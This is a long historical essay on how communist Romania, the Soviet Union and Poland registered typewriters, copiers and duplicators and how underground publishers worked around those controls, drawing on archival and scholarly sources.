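The Eighth Hungarian Tribe presented the decree as part of Ceaușescu's "new offensive" against three million Hungarians in Transylvania. Amnesty International put the minority at 1.7 to 2.0 million, about 8 or 9 per cent of Romania's population. To show the reaction in the West, the periodical listed articles from newspapers such as The Economist and Die Welt. The latest is from 8 March 1983, almost three weeks before the decree, so none of them can be a reaction to it.

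The decree covered the whole country, and Filipescu, Bugan and Băcanu were not targeted as part of a campaign against Hungarians. Hungarians still arguably had more to fear from it. The rule about public order left the decision to local officials, and the Securitate had departments in Transylvanian counties that dealt with "Hungarian nationalists". The police had also searched many Hungarian homes in 1978, according to Amnesty International, looking for copies of a letter by Károly Király, a Hungarian party official who had protested about the treatment of the minority.

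Hungarians may also have needed typewriters more. The Oradea group first sought permission to publish a legal Hungarian cultural magazine and turned to samizdat when that failed. But they also had contacts in Hungary who could supply a typewriter that no Romanian office had recorded, an option few people in Bucharest had.

It is plausible that officials used the decree more harshly against Hungarians, but the evidence so far is one uncertain case in Cluj and a general pattern of discrimination. Settling the question would require figures for the militia's refusals and confiscations by county, or ideally by nationality. If, for example, the militia had refused 5 per cent of applicants in Bucharest and 20 per cent in mostly Hungarian Harghita county, the claim would be strong.

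### Tracing and deterrence

A register can reduce dissent even if it never leads the police to anyone, as long as people believe that it could. *Ellenpontok* is good evidence of that belief. Its editors smuggled in a typewriter, risking a search at the border, because they thought the type on an ordinary one could identify them. People with less determination or no friends in Hungary may have given up, but historians can't count them because they left no files.

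How much the register deterred someone would have depended on the person. Suppose a known dissident expects a 50 per cent chance of ten years in prison for a leaflet, because officers already read his mail and have bugged his flat. If the register raises that to 55 per cent, his expected sentence goes from 5 years to 5.5, which would probably not change his mind. A careful person with no Securitate file might put the risk at 2 per cent without a register and 10 per cent with one, so the expected sentence rises from about ten weeks to a year. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the register mostly deterred people who were unknown to the Securitate but whose typewriters the militia had registered.

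Some of those people would have written by hand instead. Anton, in *Voluntary confessions. Anonymous letters and denunciations during Ceauşescu’s regime*, describes Romanians who kept writing anonymous letters about corruption and worsening living conditions. The 3,200 items the authorities held back in 1986 also date from the register's fourth year. Handwriting works well enough for a letter to one reader at a newspaper or radio station but is a bad way to produce a periodical, so the register may have limited the spread of texts more than the writing of them.

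The register was no use against people who signed their names, because the Securitate did not need a type sample to identify them. The writer Paul Goma collected well over 200 signatures for a human rights appeal in 1977. Szőcs sent the Central Committee a 14-page petition in July 1984, more than a year after the decree. COURAGE's *Doina Cornea Ad-hoc Collection at CNSAS* describes the files on the dissident Doina Cornea, which record long efforts to watch, isolate and intimidate her.

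Dissent was also scarce before the 1983 register, which suggests that the register did little to cause the scarcity. The authorities had broken up Goma's movement in 1977 with arrests, psychiatric confinement and forced labour, and later that year as many as 4,000 striking miners lost their jobs. *Ellenpontok*, which Radio Romania International calls the only Romanian samizdat that circulated beyond the country's borders, appeared before the decree. There was no obvious drop in dissent afterwards. Between 1985 and 1987, a debating group of Hungarian intellectuals called the Limes Circle produced about 900 pages of texts. It ended when the militia searched the Bucharest flat of its leader, the editor Gusztáv Molnár, who then lost his job. But these cases are too few to rule out some effect, and the older register of 1950 may have contributed to the scarcity before 1983.

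Poland also registered duplicating machines but had a far larger underground press, which makes it harder still to credit registration with keeping Romania's small. Romania differed in many other ways, including its long sentences for leaflets, its reading of mail and its pressure on critics to emigrate (Ara-Kovács left in 1983, the Tóths in 1984 and Szőcs in 1986). All of this would have discouraged potential authors even if every typewriter in the country had been anonymous. The register probably made a modest difference, mostly by making cautious people more cautious.

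## The Soviet Union: permits for copiers and the disputed registration of typewriters

The Soviet militia issued permits for printing works and duplicating machines, alongside its permits for guns and explosives, and secrecy offices in workplaces supervised the use of copiers. Many people believe that the Soviet Union also registered every typewriter, as Romania set out to do in 1983, but the evidence for that is thin, and much weaker than the evidence for these two controls. In the 1950s an ordinary citizen could apparently buy a typewriter at a Moscow department store without asking the police, whereas buying a copier required their permission.

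### Permits for guns, printing and pigeons

Berkutov's *Деятельность лицензионно-разрешительных органов в годы Великой Отечественной войны* uses police archives to describe the permit system during the Second World War. The militia issued permits for weapons, explosives, fireworks, strong poisons, and official seals and stamps. Organisations also needed a permit to open a printing works, buy printing equipment or type, or acquire a duplicating machine. The militia registered and ringed carrier pigeons too, and had 60,008 registered at the start of 1941. Berkutov's list does not include typewriters.

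| | On the books, January 1942 | On the books, January 1943 | On the books, January 1944 | Inspections in 1942 | Inspections in 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations with weapons | 27,928 | 33,381 | 34,838 | 44,411 | 59,180 |
| Explosives stores | 2,499 | 2,619 | 2,995 | 5,422 | 7,668 |
| Printing works | 3,606 | 3,341 | 3,679 | 4,681 | 5,574 |
| Organisations with duplicating machines | 8,164 | 6,821 | 6,477 | 8,459 | 7,664 |

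In 1943 the militia made nearly three inspections for each explosives store on record at the start of the year, 1.7 for each printing works and 1.1 for each organisation with a duplicating machine. An office with a stencil duplicator could therefore expect about one visit a year, even in wartime. The number of organisations with duplicating machines fell by a fifth in two years. Berkutov attributes a similar fall among organisations that handled poisons partly to evacuation, which probably explains this fall too.

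The militia's main worry about printing in these years was crime. Thieves took ration cards and type from printing works, and forgers made their own cards and coupons. In 1943 the militia recruited 230 informers in the works that printed ration cards and opened 47 cases against 192 people. A permit system for printing would have been useful to any government that rationed food, but it also let the Soviet state decide who could print anything at all, and the state kept that power after rationing ended.

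The militia did keep central samples for one kind of device, the official seal. Under a new procedure in 1944, it sent an impression of each seal to its headquarters, which could then check whether local officers had issued the permits correctly. A seal makes the same mark every time and few organisations need many of them, so this collection was far easier to manage than a file of typewriter samples.

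An organisation needed a permit before it could acquire a duplicating machine, so the permit was a licence in the full sense. Berkutov describes weapons permits for individuals but lists only institutions as users of duplicating machines. The Romanian regulations of 1983 likewise provided only for institutions to use these machines.

### The First Department and the copier

Once an organisation had its machine, the First Department, the office that guarded secrets under KGB supervision, often decided who could use it. Lezina reports in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* that such offices existed almost everywhere, including in bakeries, dairies, sewing factories and state farms. The departments registered, stored, copied and distributed secret documents, and employees could get those documents only from them. Their staff followed a top-secret instruction that grew from 27 pages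 in 1929 to 222 in 1987.

*The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes the 1948 version of this instruction. Each organisation had to have a separate room for typing secret papers. Typists could not keep documents in their desks overnight. At the end of the day they had to hand in their spoiled pages and the sheets that protected the typewriter's roller, presumably because the keys had left a readable impression on those sheets.

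Photocopiers fitted easily into this routine. According to Siddiqi, an employee had to fill in many forms to assure the First Department that the papers to be copied contained no secrets. The First Department also feared that someone would copy anti-Soviet material, especially on national holidays, when offices were empty. Its staff covered and sealed each copier before the holiday and afterwards checked the seal, which any sheet coming out of the machine would have broken.

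By this point the First Department was both protecting state secrets and restricting what citizens could read. The forms served the first purpose, and many Western defence firms would have had something like them. The holiday seals were meant to stop the spread of banned writing, such as poems, that contained no state secrets. The same officials did both jobs because they already had the keys, the forms and direct contact with the KGB.

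In some places an ordinary manager did the checking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes the newspaper Moscow News in September 1987, well into Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. The paper had six Xerox machines in a back office, run by young clerks. To get a copy, an employee needed signed permission from the head of the secretariat, which handled the details of putting the paper together. The head looked over the material before signing.

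Because the secretariat read each text before it was copied, it needed no type samples and could stop an unwelcome text in advance. A police examiner with a file of type samples could start work only after a leaflet had turned up. Prior review requires someone to read everything, however, which is manageable for six machines in one room but hopeless for typewriters on desks all over the country.

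### Copying after hours

The check also depended on colleagues being strict with each other. The reporter for The Christian Science Monitor avoided it several times by smiling sweetly, and staff members went into the locked office after hours to make copies for themselves.

Kuibyshev, now Samara, was a riskier place to try this. The Volga city was closed to foreigners, and most of its factories worked for the military. Valery Pavlukevich, who worked at a state archive there in the 1970s, told Laurence in *Samizdat in Samara* that people at the large factories used the photocopiers for technical drawings during the day and for novels after work. Anyone caught doing this went straight to the KGB. At the archive, the managers feared samizdat and let only trusted employees use the copier.

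The novels were unwieldy volumes of 500 or 600 pages, with text on one side of thick, poor-quality paper. People photographed the illustrations separately and glued the prints into each copy. Demand was so high that a borrower might get a book for only a day or two.

Pavlukevich dates this trade to the early 1970s, while Siddiqi says the first rudimentary copiers reached workplaces in the late 1970s. Both may be right, because a big engineering plant had drawings to reproduce and could well have had a machine years before an ordinary office did.

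Most of what people copied in the factories was popular fiction, such as the French *Angélique* romances, which was hard to find in the shops but not especially dangerous. They usually typed political texts instead. Pavlukevich told Laurence that running off 100 copies of something by Alexander Solzhenitsyn could put a person in prison. At five copies per typing, making 100 copies meant typing the text 20 times. The controls on copiers didn't stop all unauthorized copying, but they left the most sensitive texts mostly to typewriters, which were the slowest machines, and that was probably good enough for the KGB.

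### Fridkin's photocopier

The best-known story about Soviet copiers is about one of the first, which Vladimir Fridkin built in 1953 at an institute for printing machinery. Fridkin had graduated in physics from Moscow State University in 1952 with excellent marks but could not find a research job, because the institutes were turning Jews away in Stalin's last years. Friends of his late father found him the place at the printing institute. Fridkin told the story to Lang (2015), in *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan tell it in more detail in *The Red Web*, whose first chapter appears on the website vpnMentor as Keren's *Free Chapter of The Red Web*.

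This type of photocopier puts a static charge on a plate whose coating conducts electricity only in the light, then projects the original onto the plate. The charge drains from the bright areas and stays in the dark ones, where it attracts a powder that the machine transfers to paper. According to Soldatov and Borogan, Fridkin started with sulphur crystals, a photographic enlarger and a generator, and one of his first successes was a picture of the square in front of the Kremlin. His director had the institute's designers turn the apparatus into a single machine, a box more than three feet high with two cylinders on top.

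A minister came to see Fridkin's machine and ordered mass production at a factory in Chișinău, in Soviet Moldavia, and the state set up a research institute for the technology in Vilnius. Fridkin got a bonus and appeared on television. In 1955 he moved to the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow and took his copier with him.

The copier was immediately popular at the institute, which displayed new foreign journals each week. Researchers could read the journals but not take them home. Photographing an article and developing the film was slow, but now they could go to Fridkin's room and leave with a copy.

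Then a woman from the institute's secrecy office, whom Fridkin knew and liked, told him that the machine had to go because someone might come in while he was out and copy forbidden texts. Fridkin thought of asking the director, Alexei Shubnikov, to defend the machine but decided Shubnikov was too busy. The copier ended up on a dump, except for its shiny selenium plate, which the women of the institute hung in their washroom as a mirror.

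Soldatov and Borogan date the removal to 1957. Fridkin gave Lang no date, but he said he was still Shubnikov's graduate student at the time, and he defended his first dissertation in 1958, so 1957 fits. He also told Lang that the worry arose because manuscripts by Solzhenitsyn were circulating, but in 1957 Solzhenitsyn was an unknown schoolteacher, and he published nothing until 1962. Fridkin was 85 when he gave the interview and had probably mixed in a reason from the following decade. In *The Red Web*, the woman mentions only "prohibited materials", which is more believable.

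The two versions also differ on whether Fridkin knew of earlier work. He told Lang that he had not known about the work of Chester Carlson, the American who patented the process. In Soldatov and Borogan's version, he got the idea from an article by Carlson in the Lenin Library. He also called his machine the first in the world, which is wrong, because the American company Haloid, later renamed Xerox, was already selling copiers by 1950. None of this casts much doubt on the removal, but both versions seem to come from Fridkin's own memory, so they should count as one source.

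If the story is broadly right, the authorities destroyed a photocopier in Moscow while a state factory was making others like it. They evidently objected to its being in an open room that any researcher could enter, rather than to photocopiers in general. The institute did no secret research, and nobody accused Fridkin or his colleagues of copying anything illegal.

The factory in Chișinău stopped production after a few years. The machines' poor quality may have been reason enough, though Soldatov and Borogan suggest it was hardly a reason to stop making them. Fridkin himself told Lang that American and British technology was much better within five or six years, and that in the 1960s the state bought Xerox machines for government offices, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. These imports were kept locked up. Many factories and institutes, eventually including Fridkin's, had a special employee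 to run the copier under KGB supervision.

### The claim of a universal typewriter register

Some claims about typewriters are stronger than others. Wright's *1962 Moskva 6 Serial # 89894* (2019), a collector's note on a Soviet portable, gives the common version, that owners registered all typewriters with the local police, but introduces it with "As I understand it". Soldatov and Borogan write that the KGB required samples from all typewriters for its files. Their chapter cites sources for many statements but not for that one.

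Pavlukevich was more careful. He told Laurence as a fact that people had to register electric typewriters with the KGB, but he attributed to dissidents the claim that the local KGB had a card index with specimens from every typewriter in Kuibyshev. He had evidently not seen the index or met anyone who had.

Electric typewriters were mostly used in offices, where collecting samples would have been easy. The First Department was already in the building and supervised the people who typed secret papers, so it could have asked for a page from each machine and sent the pages to the KGB. Romania's workplaces produced such sheets every January. Many Soviet offices quite likely did something similar, but the claim rests on memoirs, and no one cites an order requiring it.

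The known rules do not settle whether typewriters had to be registered. Berkutov's list of permits leaves out typewriters but covers only the war years. Siddiqi describes the 1948 instruction as dealing with where people typed secret documents and what happened to spoiled sheets, not with type samples. An order about office machines could still be classified. Lezina cites an estimate that up to 70 per cent of the regulations in force in the late 1980s were secret.

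Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the missing evidence that private typewriters were registered. A First Department could carry out a secret order, but private owners had to be told about a rule to obey it. Romania, by contrast, published its rules. The Soviet state also had experience with registering household equipment, since it made people register their radio sets until 1962, according to Soldatov and Borogan. If typewriter owners had also had to register, some should have kept their certificates.

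A few typewriters survive with their original sales papers. *1951 Moskva 2 Serial # 32771* (Efremov, 2025) describes a portable that left the factory on 13 June 1951 and was sold by a shop near the Kremlin on 4 July for 1,000 rubles. The buyer, E. E. Tomskikh, seems not to have been in the shop, which sent the machine to Vladivostok, more than 9,000 kilometres away. The papers include a receipt, a "passport" (a product certificate) and a control sheet typed at the factory to test the machine. They do not include a militia permit, even though the sale took place under Stalin.

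The control sheet is the most interesting item because it combines a type sample with the buyer's name, as a police file would. But the sheet stayed with the typewriter, so the police could use it only if they already had the machine. Efremov also considers a buyer's name highly unusual in factory papers of this kind and suspects a special order.

*1956 Moskva 4 Serial # 6553* (Shipilov, 2026) describes a more ordinary sale. The factory finished the typewriter on 17 March 1956, and a department store in central Moscow sold it a week later for 1,050 rubles. The papers again include a certificate and a sheet of type. The shop assistant wrote the date, price, make and serial number on the receipt, but got one digit of the serial number wrong, apparently because the metal casing partly hid it. Under the Romanian rules of 1983, that mistake would have caused trouble when the owner first took the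 typewriter in for repair.

The factory could have typed a second copy of each control sheet for the KGB, and some dissidents may have believed it did. Pavlukevich told Laurence that samizdat typists in Kuibyshev especially prized typewriters from before the revolution, because the KGB had no samples from them. That belief makes sense only if the KGB got its samples from factories or shops, because officers who collected pages from owners could have sampled an old typewriter as easily as a new one.

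A file of factory sheets would also have been of limited use. If the KGB had matched a leaflet to the 1956 typewriter through such a file, it would have learned the serial number and perhaps the store, but the buyer's name only if the store had recorded it. The type would have worn since 1956, making a match harder. The file would also have missed imported typewriters, such as the Erika, unless someone had sampled them at the border.

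Two sets of papers are little evidence, and both date from the 1950s, before samizdat worried the KGB much. The rules might have become stricter later, or differed between cities. Gorbanevskaya's altered keys do not help decide the question, because her typed poems could have served as the sample. For now, the permits for duplicating machines are well established and the sampling of office typewriters is plausible, but the registration of all private typewriters is a claim that people repeat without a source.

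As in Romania, the rumour may have deterred some typists even if no card index existed, and the KGB had no reason to correct it.

### Personal computers and printers

The first Soviet computers did not threaten these controls. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that large mainframes in institutions suited the state's plans to run the economy from a central data bank. Personal computers gave individuals similar power, and anyone who also had a printer could print as many clean copies of a text as they had paper for.

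The CIA paper *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program*, from the mid-1980s, predicted that a personal computer with a word processor and a printer could "revolutionize" samizdat. It also noted that factory managers could use computers to challenge planners' production quotas. Some Soviet officials therefore wanted people to share a department's mainframe, where their work was easier to control.

The state controlled personal computers mostly by restricting where they were kept. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported that the government was limiting them to places like classrooms and community centres, where someone could supervise the users. It also said the Kremlin was unlikely to let computers with printers become common in homes.

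Few people could have bought a computer in any case. The Soviet Agat cost at least $3,600, or about 17 months' pay for a typical worker. The CIA thought the most serious obstacles for schools were the shortage of equipment and the lack of trained teachers, not political resistance. Western governments added to the shortage with export controls, which they lifted for IBM AT-class computers only in August 1989, according to COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). It is hard to say how many more computers Soviet citizens would have had if their own government had been relaxed about them.

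In offices, the First Departments applied their rules for copiers. Siddiqi found that for a time they sealed the printers over holidays but ignored the computers, because a computer neither used nor produced paper. This had some logic, since a text on a disk had to be printed before anyone could post it on a wall. But an employee could take the disk to a printer elsewhere, or copy it in minutes for a friend with access to another computer. Siddiqi regards the practice as part of a general fixation on documents as objects, in which officials paid more attention to the paper than to the information on it.

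### What the controls cost

Siddiqi reports that the economic historian Mark Harrison has compared the paperwork of Soviet secrecy to "a secrecy tax on the turnover of government business". The comparison fits because the paperwork grew with the amount of work an office did. Each secret document needed entries in logs, receipts and inventories, and somebody had to store those as well. But the tax covers the whole secrecy system, of which copying was only a small part. Siddiqi gives no percentage for it, and individual cases give a better idea of the burden.

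In one of them, from 1969, engineers came back from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the ordinary typing pool typed. It then emerged that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The First Department told the engineers to write the whole report out again by hand so that the secret typing pool could retype it. At six pages an hour, the typing alone would have taken 58 hours. After heavy pressure from the head of the organisation, the First Department settled for having the back of every page stamped with a false statement that the secret pool had typed it.

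In another case, an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow lost two copies of a report on missile guidance in September 1954. A commission concluded that the report contained nothing secret, but the institute kept looking because the cover was stamped "secret". That autumn it extended the search to at least three other institutes, but it never found the copies.

The harm that locked copiers did to science is harder to measure. Fridkin's colleagues lost a quick way to take foreign articles home and had to go back to reading them at the display or photographing them. As a hypothetical example, if 50 researchers at an institute each lost an hour a week, the institute would lose about 2,500 hours a year, more than one full-time job. This estimate leaves out the articles that people did not bother to copy at all.

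Secrecy took up staff as well as time. Siddiqi describes a 1987 report from an institute that designed copying machines for the civilian economy. Because a small unit there had defence contracts, the institute had four separate groups to protect its secrets, including guards, a First Department and a team to stop foreign spies from listening to its telephone calls by radio.

### The end of the copier controls

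The controls seem to have faded over several years. Siddiqi writes that First Departments did not fully stop sealing machines until the late 1980s, during Gorbachev's reforms, but cites no order that ended the practice. Moscow News still had its locked room and signed requests in September 1987.

The state still restricted the copying business at the end of 1988. By then Soviet law allowed cooperatives, which were in effect small private firms. The USSR Council of Ministers' *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* (1988), an appendix to a resolution of 29 December, barred them from publishing works of science, literature or art. It allowed them to make copying equipment or reproduce printed matter only under contract with state organisations that did this as their main business. The outright bans also covered weapons, explosives, toxic substances and the making of stamps, so the list still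 included much of what had been on the wartime permit list 45 years earlier.

The last elements of state censorship ended around mid-1990, according to *Soviet press finds 'freedom' difficult* (Glushchenko, 1991). Requiring a permit for a duplicating machine made little sense after that, since the state no longer decided what people could print.

Dissidents in Kuibyshev were still working around the controls until then. From 1988 they published a magazine called *Samara* in runs of 100 to 200 copies. Pavlukevich told Laurence in their interview that a small printer in Lithuania produced it and the dissidents brought it home by train in the linings of their travel bags. The KGB usually searched suitcases on trains from the Baltic republics but for some reason ignored weekend bags. The risk was much lower by this time: the KGB put heavy pressure on the city's dissidents but arrested none of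 the magazine's authors or distributors, and 40 issues had come out by 1990. Within another year the new legal newspapers were openly printing the same banned writers, and hardly anyone needed samizdat.

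## Poland: the 1975 register of duplicating machines and the underground press

Poland registered machines that could make many copies of a page but, judging by the published rules, not typewriters. From 1975, a private person, association or church with a duplicator needed a stamped registration form to buy stencils for it. In 1976 two groups of young people smuggled in unregistered duplicators, and by early 1984 about 750 illegal periodicals were being published. The register failed to stop unauthorised printing, and the secret police's figures help to explain why.

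### Duplicators and stencils before 1975

The communist government gave censorship a legal basis in 1946. According to *Books Are Weapons* (2017), Siobhan Doucette's history of the Polish independent press, the government also took over the sale and distribution of paper and printing supplies and made publishers obtain state licences. People and institutions had until 15 June 1952 to register duplicators and machines that copied onto light-sensitive paper, under an order of 28 May published in the government gazette, Monitor Polski (*Zarządzenie Naczelnego Dyrektora Głównego Urzędu Kontroli Prasy, Publikacyj i Widowisk*).

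Each holder also had to log every text they copied, with its date, contents, author and number of pages. Shops recorded who bought each duplicator and, when they sold stencils, the number of the buyer's registration document. An inspector could compare the shop's records with the holder's log. If a parish had bought 50 stencils but logged only ten one-page notices, the priest would have to account for the other 40. By the early 1970s, shops that sold stencils had to register too. A December 1972 amendment in Monitor Polski specified which local offices kept the lists.

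### The order of 16 June 1975

The censorship office replaced these rules with a new order that took effect on 1 July 1975. Under section 9 of the order, Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie Prezesa Głównego Urzędu Kontroli Prasy, Publikacji i Widowisk* (1975), all holders of printing or duplicating equipment, whether or not they were part of the state, had to keep an inventory book. It listed each machine's name, make, serial number and source, so a machine with no lawful source would stand out at an inspection.

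Section 10 also required holders to keep an order book. For each job they recorded the customer's name and address, the title, the format, the number of copies, the date of the censor's consent and the date they finished. For a rubber stamp, they added an impression of the stamp and the identity card number of the person who collected it. Section 12 required printers to keep the written order and the approved text for two years and the order book for ten. They did not have to keep a copy of the work for runs of 50 or fewer if they had a written order that described the contents exactly.

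Section 7 complemented these books by requiring every printed item to carry the names of the publisher and printer, the order number, the print run and the censor's symbol. A censor who disliked a brochure in 1984 could take the order number from its last page and find the customer in a book from 1975. The authorities therefore did not need to examine type for chipped letters to trace legal printing. Underground printers left off the required details, which made their pages obviously illegal but gave no clue to where they came from.

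Sections 13 and 14 required private persons, associations, churches and other religious bodies to register their machines with the censor. They had to report a machine within 14 days of getting it, and any later change within 14 days. A full printing works also needed a permit from the Minister of Culture and Art. The holder of a duplicator filled in two copies of a form and got one back stamped.

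That stamped copy was also the permit to buy stencils, hectograph carbon and light-sensitive paper. A stencil duplicator needs a new stencil for every page of text, a spirit duplicator needs hectograph carbon to make its master sheets, and some office copiers print only on light-sensitive paper. Someone who hid an unregistered machine could therefore run out of supplies within weeks, unless they got more from a friend in an office or on the black market. The order lists no grounds for refusing the stamp, so this was formally a register and not a licence, but an official could presumably keep a duplicator idle for months by delaying the stamp.

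Section 16 let the censor's staff inspect machines on site and, if necessary, study the books elsewhere. It also let them enter plants that did not have to register with the censor, if controlling the spread of information required it.

### Whether the rules covered typewriters

The 1975 order does not mention typewriters. It applies to equipment that produces publications and illustrations by mechanical, chemical or other means, and a hostile official could have interpreted that to include typewriters. But the supplies listed on the stamped form were of little use to someone typing ordinary carbon copies. The regulation that followed, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów* (1984), has an annex listing 14 kinds of equipment, ranging from typesetting machines to photocopiers and hand-operated screen-printing devices, and it does not include typewriters.

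Culture.pl's *Drugi Obieg: The Underground Publishers That Defied the Communist Regime* gives a harsher account, saying that people could go to jail for owning a duplicator in the 1970s and 1980s, and could be severely punished for owning a typewriter under martial law, which began in December 1981. That may be true of some people whose homes the police searched. Sejm Library (2019) also reports that the authorities confiscated and destroyed typewriters along with duplicators and paper. Officers could seize typewriters without a list of owners, so the seizures are not evidence of a typewriter register.

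The police did study typewritten text. In *Drugi obieg wydawniczy w oczach Służby Bezpieczeństwa*, Olaszek and Wołk describe a file of anonymous documents at the militia's forensic department. For each underground paper that officers brought in, the staff recorded the printing method, paper, typeface and typewriter. Checking new finds against the file was a basic step in an investigation. The file never reached the archive that holds the secret police's records, so nobody knows how big it was. The police could have used it to show that two papers came from the same typewriter, but not whose typewriter it was, because they had no named samples like Romania's for comparison.

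### How the state registered its own machines

Poland's register covered the state's own duplicating machines, but under separate rules. The prime minister's regulation of 22 April 1975, Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Prezesa Rady Ministrów* (1975), required all duplicating equipment to be registered. Ministries, provincial authorities and central boards had to write the registration rules for machines belonging to state bodies, cooperatives and the larger official organisations, such as those in a steelworks, in agreement with the censorship office. Everyone else, including parishes, came under the censor's order of June. Proposals for chip registers face a similar choice about whether to put government computers under separate rules.

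This made sense because the ministries already managed the factories, and the censorship office could hardly have tracked every copier in a state-run economy. State enterprises still had to keep the inventory and order books, and the censor's inspectors could enter their premises.

The same regulation exempted most material for internal use in state offices and enterprises from censorship, so factory print rooms ran jobs without a censor's stamp every day. If an employee printed an illegal bulletin in the evening, the missing stamp would not have made a colleague suspicious, though the text would have. State print rooms later became an important source of underground printing.

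### The 1984 rules and permits for a future emergency

The 1984 regulation made registration something close to a licence. It moved the register from the censor to the provincial administration, except for machines that ministries and cooperative unions listed themselves, and required everyone to register again by the end of the year. Applicants now had to explain why they needed a duplicator and name a person responsible for its use and security. The registration document authorised them to buy printing materials in general, not just the three items on the 1975 form. The registering body could withdraw the document if somebody used the machine to break the press law or any other law.

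Martial law in Poland ended in July 1983, and that December parliament passed an act on states of emergency. Monitor Polski's *Zarządzenie Prezesa Głównego Urzędu Kontroli Publikacji i Widowisk* (1985), an order of 18 February 1985, then set out the detailed rules for printing during an emergency. It would apply in any area where the government had declared an emergency because of a threat to internal security. Anyone there who used printing or duplicating equipment, or equipment to record pictures, speech or sound for the public, would need a second permit on top of the one they already had.

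If the government had declared an emergency in Gdańsk, a parish with a registered spirit duplicator would have had to stop using it at once and lock it up. The provincial governor would have promptly sent the register to the district censorship office, which could then have told the parish to apply for an emergency permit. The priest would have had to describe how he kept unauthorised people away from the machine, and the office could have granted the permit only if it was satisfied that the duplicator would not threaten state security. A shipyard would also have had to stop duplicating, but it would have applied to a minister or the governor for its permit.

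| | State enterprise | Parish or private owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and order books, 1975 | Required | Required |
| Registration, 1975 | Under rules written by its ministry or another higher body | With the censorship office |
| Registration, 1984 | With its ministry or the provincial administration | With the provincial administration |
| Emergency permit, 1985 | From a minister or the provincial governor | From the district censorship office |

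The order reversed the normal rule, under which a registered owner could keep printing until an official objected. It would also have given the register a new use, as a list of people to silence or vet. But the register listed the people who had obeyed the law, and underground printers would have ignored this order as they had ignored the others. The government never declared such an emergency before communist rule ended, so it never tested the plan.

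### From carbon copies to duplicators

Poles called their underground press the "second circulation" rather than samizdat because they mostly printed it. According to *Books Are Weapons*, the two groups that smuggled in duplicators in 1976 acted independently of each other and of the Workers' Defence Committee, an opposition group that intellectuals founded that year to help persecuted strikers. By 1977 there were publications specifically for workers and for farmers. The writer Jacek Bocheński called the use of duplicators "a revolution in scale within the entire bloc".

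The simplest stencil printing needed very little equipment. As Olaszek and Wołk explain, a typist put a waxy stencil into a typewriter, and the keys cut the text into it. The printer fixed the stencil to a frame, laid paper underneath and drew an inked roller across, which pressed ink through the letters. At first this took two people, one to roll and one to lift the frame and take out the sheet. Witold Łuczywo tied a piece of sewing elastic to the frame so that it sprang up by itself, which let one person do the job. A stencil lasted for 2,000 to 3,000 copies, so one typing produced hundreds of times as many copies as it did with carbon paper.

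To screen print a text, printers stretched cloth over a frame, coated it with a light-sensitive emulsion and exposed it through a transparency of the text, so that ink passed through only where the letters were. By the usual account, printers who could not get proper ink mixed pigment into washing paste. Offset presses, which printed from plates, were faster, but they were noisy, needed special ink and mostly came from abroad.

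| Method | Copies from one master | Speed | Illegal periodicals using it, June 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen printing | 500–800 (police) or up to 30,000 (historians) | Slow, by hand | 169 |
| Stencil duplicator | 2,000–3,000 | Up to 2,000 an hour if electric | 131 |
| Offset press | Tens of thousands | Up to 5,000 an hour | 94 |
| Photocopier and others | No estimate | No estimate | 17 |

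The two figures for screen printing probably refer to equipment of different quality, since the police were describing the most primitive frames. The table also shows a weakness in the 1975 order, because 263 of the 411 periodicals came from screens or offset presses, which needed none of the three supplies on the stamped form. The government seems to have noticed, since the 1984 annex included hand-operated screen-printing devices and the new document covered printing materials generally. But a frame and cloth had no serial number, and a printer could replace them in an afternoon.

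People also built more elaborate machines. Jan Strękowski's chapter in *Duplicator Underground*, a collection on independent publishing in communist Poland, covers the underground production of printing equipment. Its title includes the nicknames "the Glutton" and LEGO.

### How much the underground printed

The best figures come from an analysis that the Security Service (SB), Poland's secret police, wrote in mid-1987 and Olaszek and Wołk later published. The SB counted 1,759 illegal periodicals between the start of martial law and June 1987, including 367 in Warsaw and at least two in every province. Underground publishers also produced 2,361 books and pamphlets from 1982 onwards. Output peaked in 1983 at 605 titles, about a quarter of them connected with the pope's visit. Olaszek and Wołk point out that the SB missed some titles, so these figures are minimums.

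Most periodicals were short and had small print runs. Of the 411 still appearing in June 1987, 63 per cent had no more than four pages. The SB estimated print runs at 50 to 1,500 copies for factory bulletins and 400 to 3,000 for regional papers. It had to estimate because publishers exaggerated their own figures and the police did not know where most of the presses were. *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, the Warsaw weekly of the trade union Solidarity, had a print run of 30,000, or as many as 50,000 with its regional editions. Its staff made 10 to 15 sets of offset plates for each issue and sent them to other large cities for printing, so a raid on one press could not stop the whole run.

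The SB also estimated that the underground used about 1,000 tonnes of paper a year. That is roughly 227 million A4 sheets, or six for every person in Poland. If printers used both sides, 110 electric duplicators running 40 hours a week could have printed all of it. The real number of machines must have been much higher, because frames were slow and equipment often sat unused in hiding.

Literature was a large part of the underground press's output. The government banned the poet Czesław Miłosz's work in 1951, but underground publishers printed it in 132 editions. Polish History's *A Community in print* reports that when Miłosz visited Warsaw in 1981, after winning the Nobel Prize, he went to a private apartment to meet the people who printed his poems.

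### Where the machines and paper came from

After the smuggled duplicators of 1976, a larger supply came in 1980 and 1981, when Solidarity was legal and machines and printing equipment reached it with no effective control. When the government banned the union's activities and took over its property in December 1981, it recovered almost none of this equipment, according to the SB, because activists had hidden it. The analysts attributed the growth of illegal periodicals between 1983 and 1985 to these machines. The register had in effect missed more than a year of imports, and strict enforcement afterwards could not make up for that.

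More equipment arrived between 1983 and 1986 through the underground union's offices in Belgium, France and Sweden. It came with charitable aid, in parcels, on international lorries and with private travellers. The SB admitted it could not say how much had got in. Underground printers installed some of it in detached houses outside Warsaw, where neighbours were less likely to hear it.

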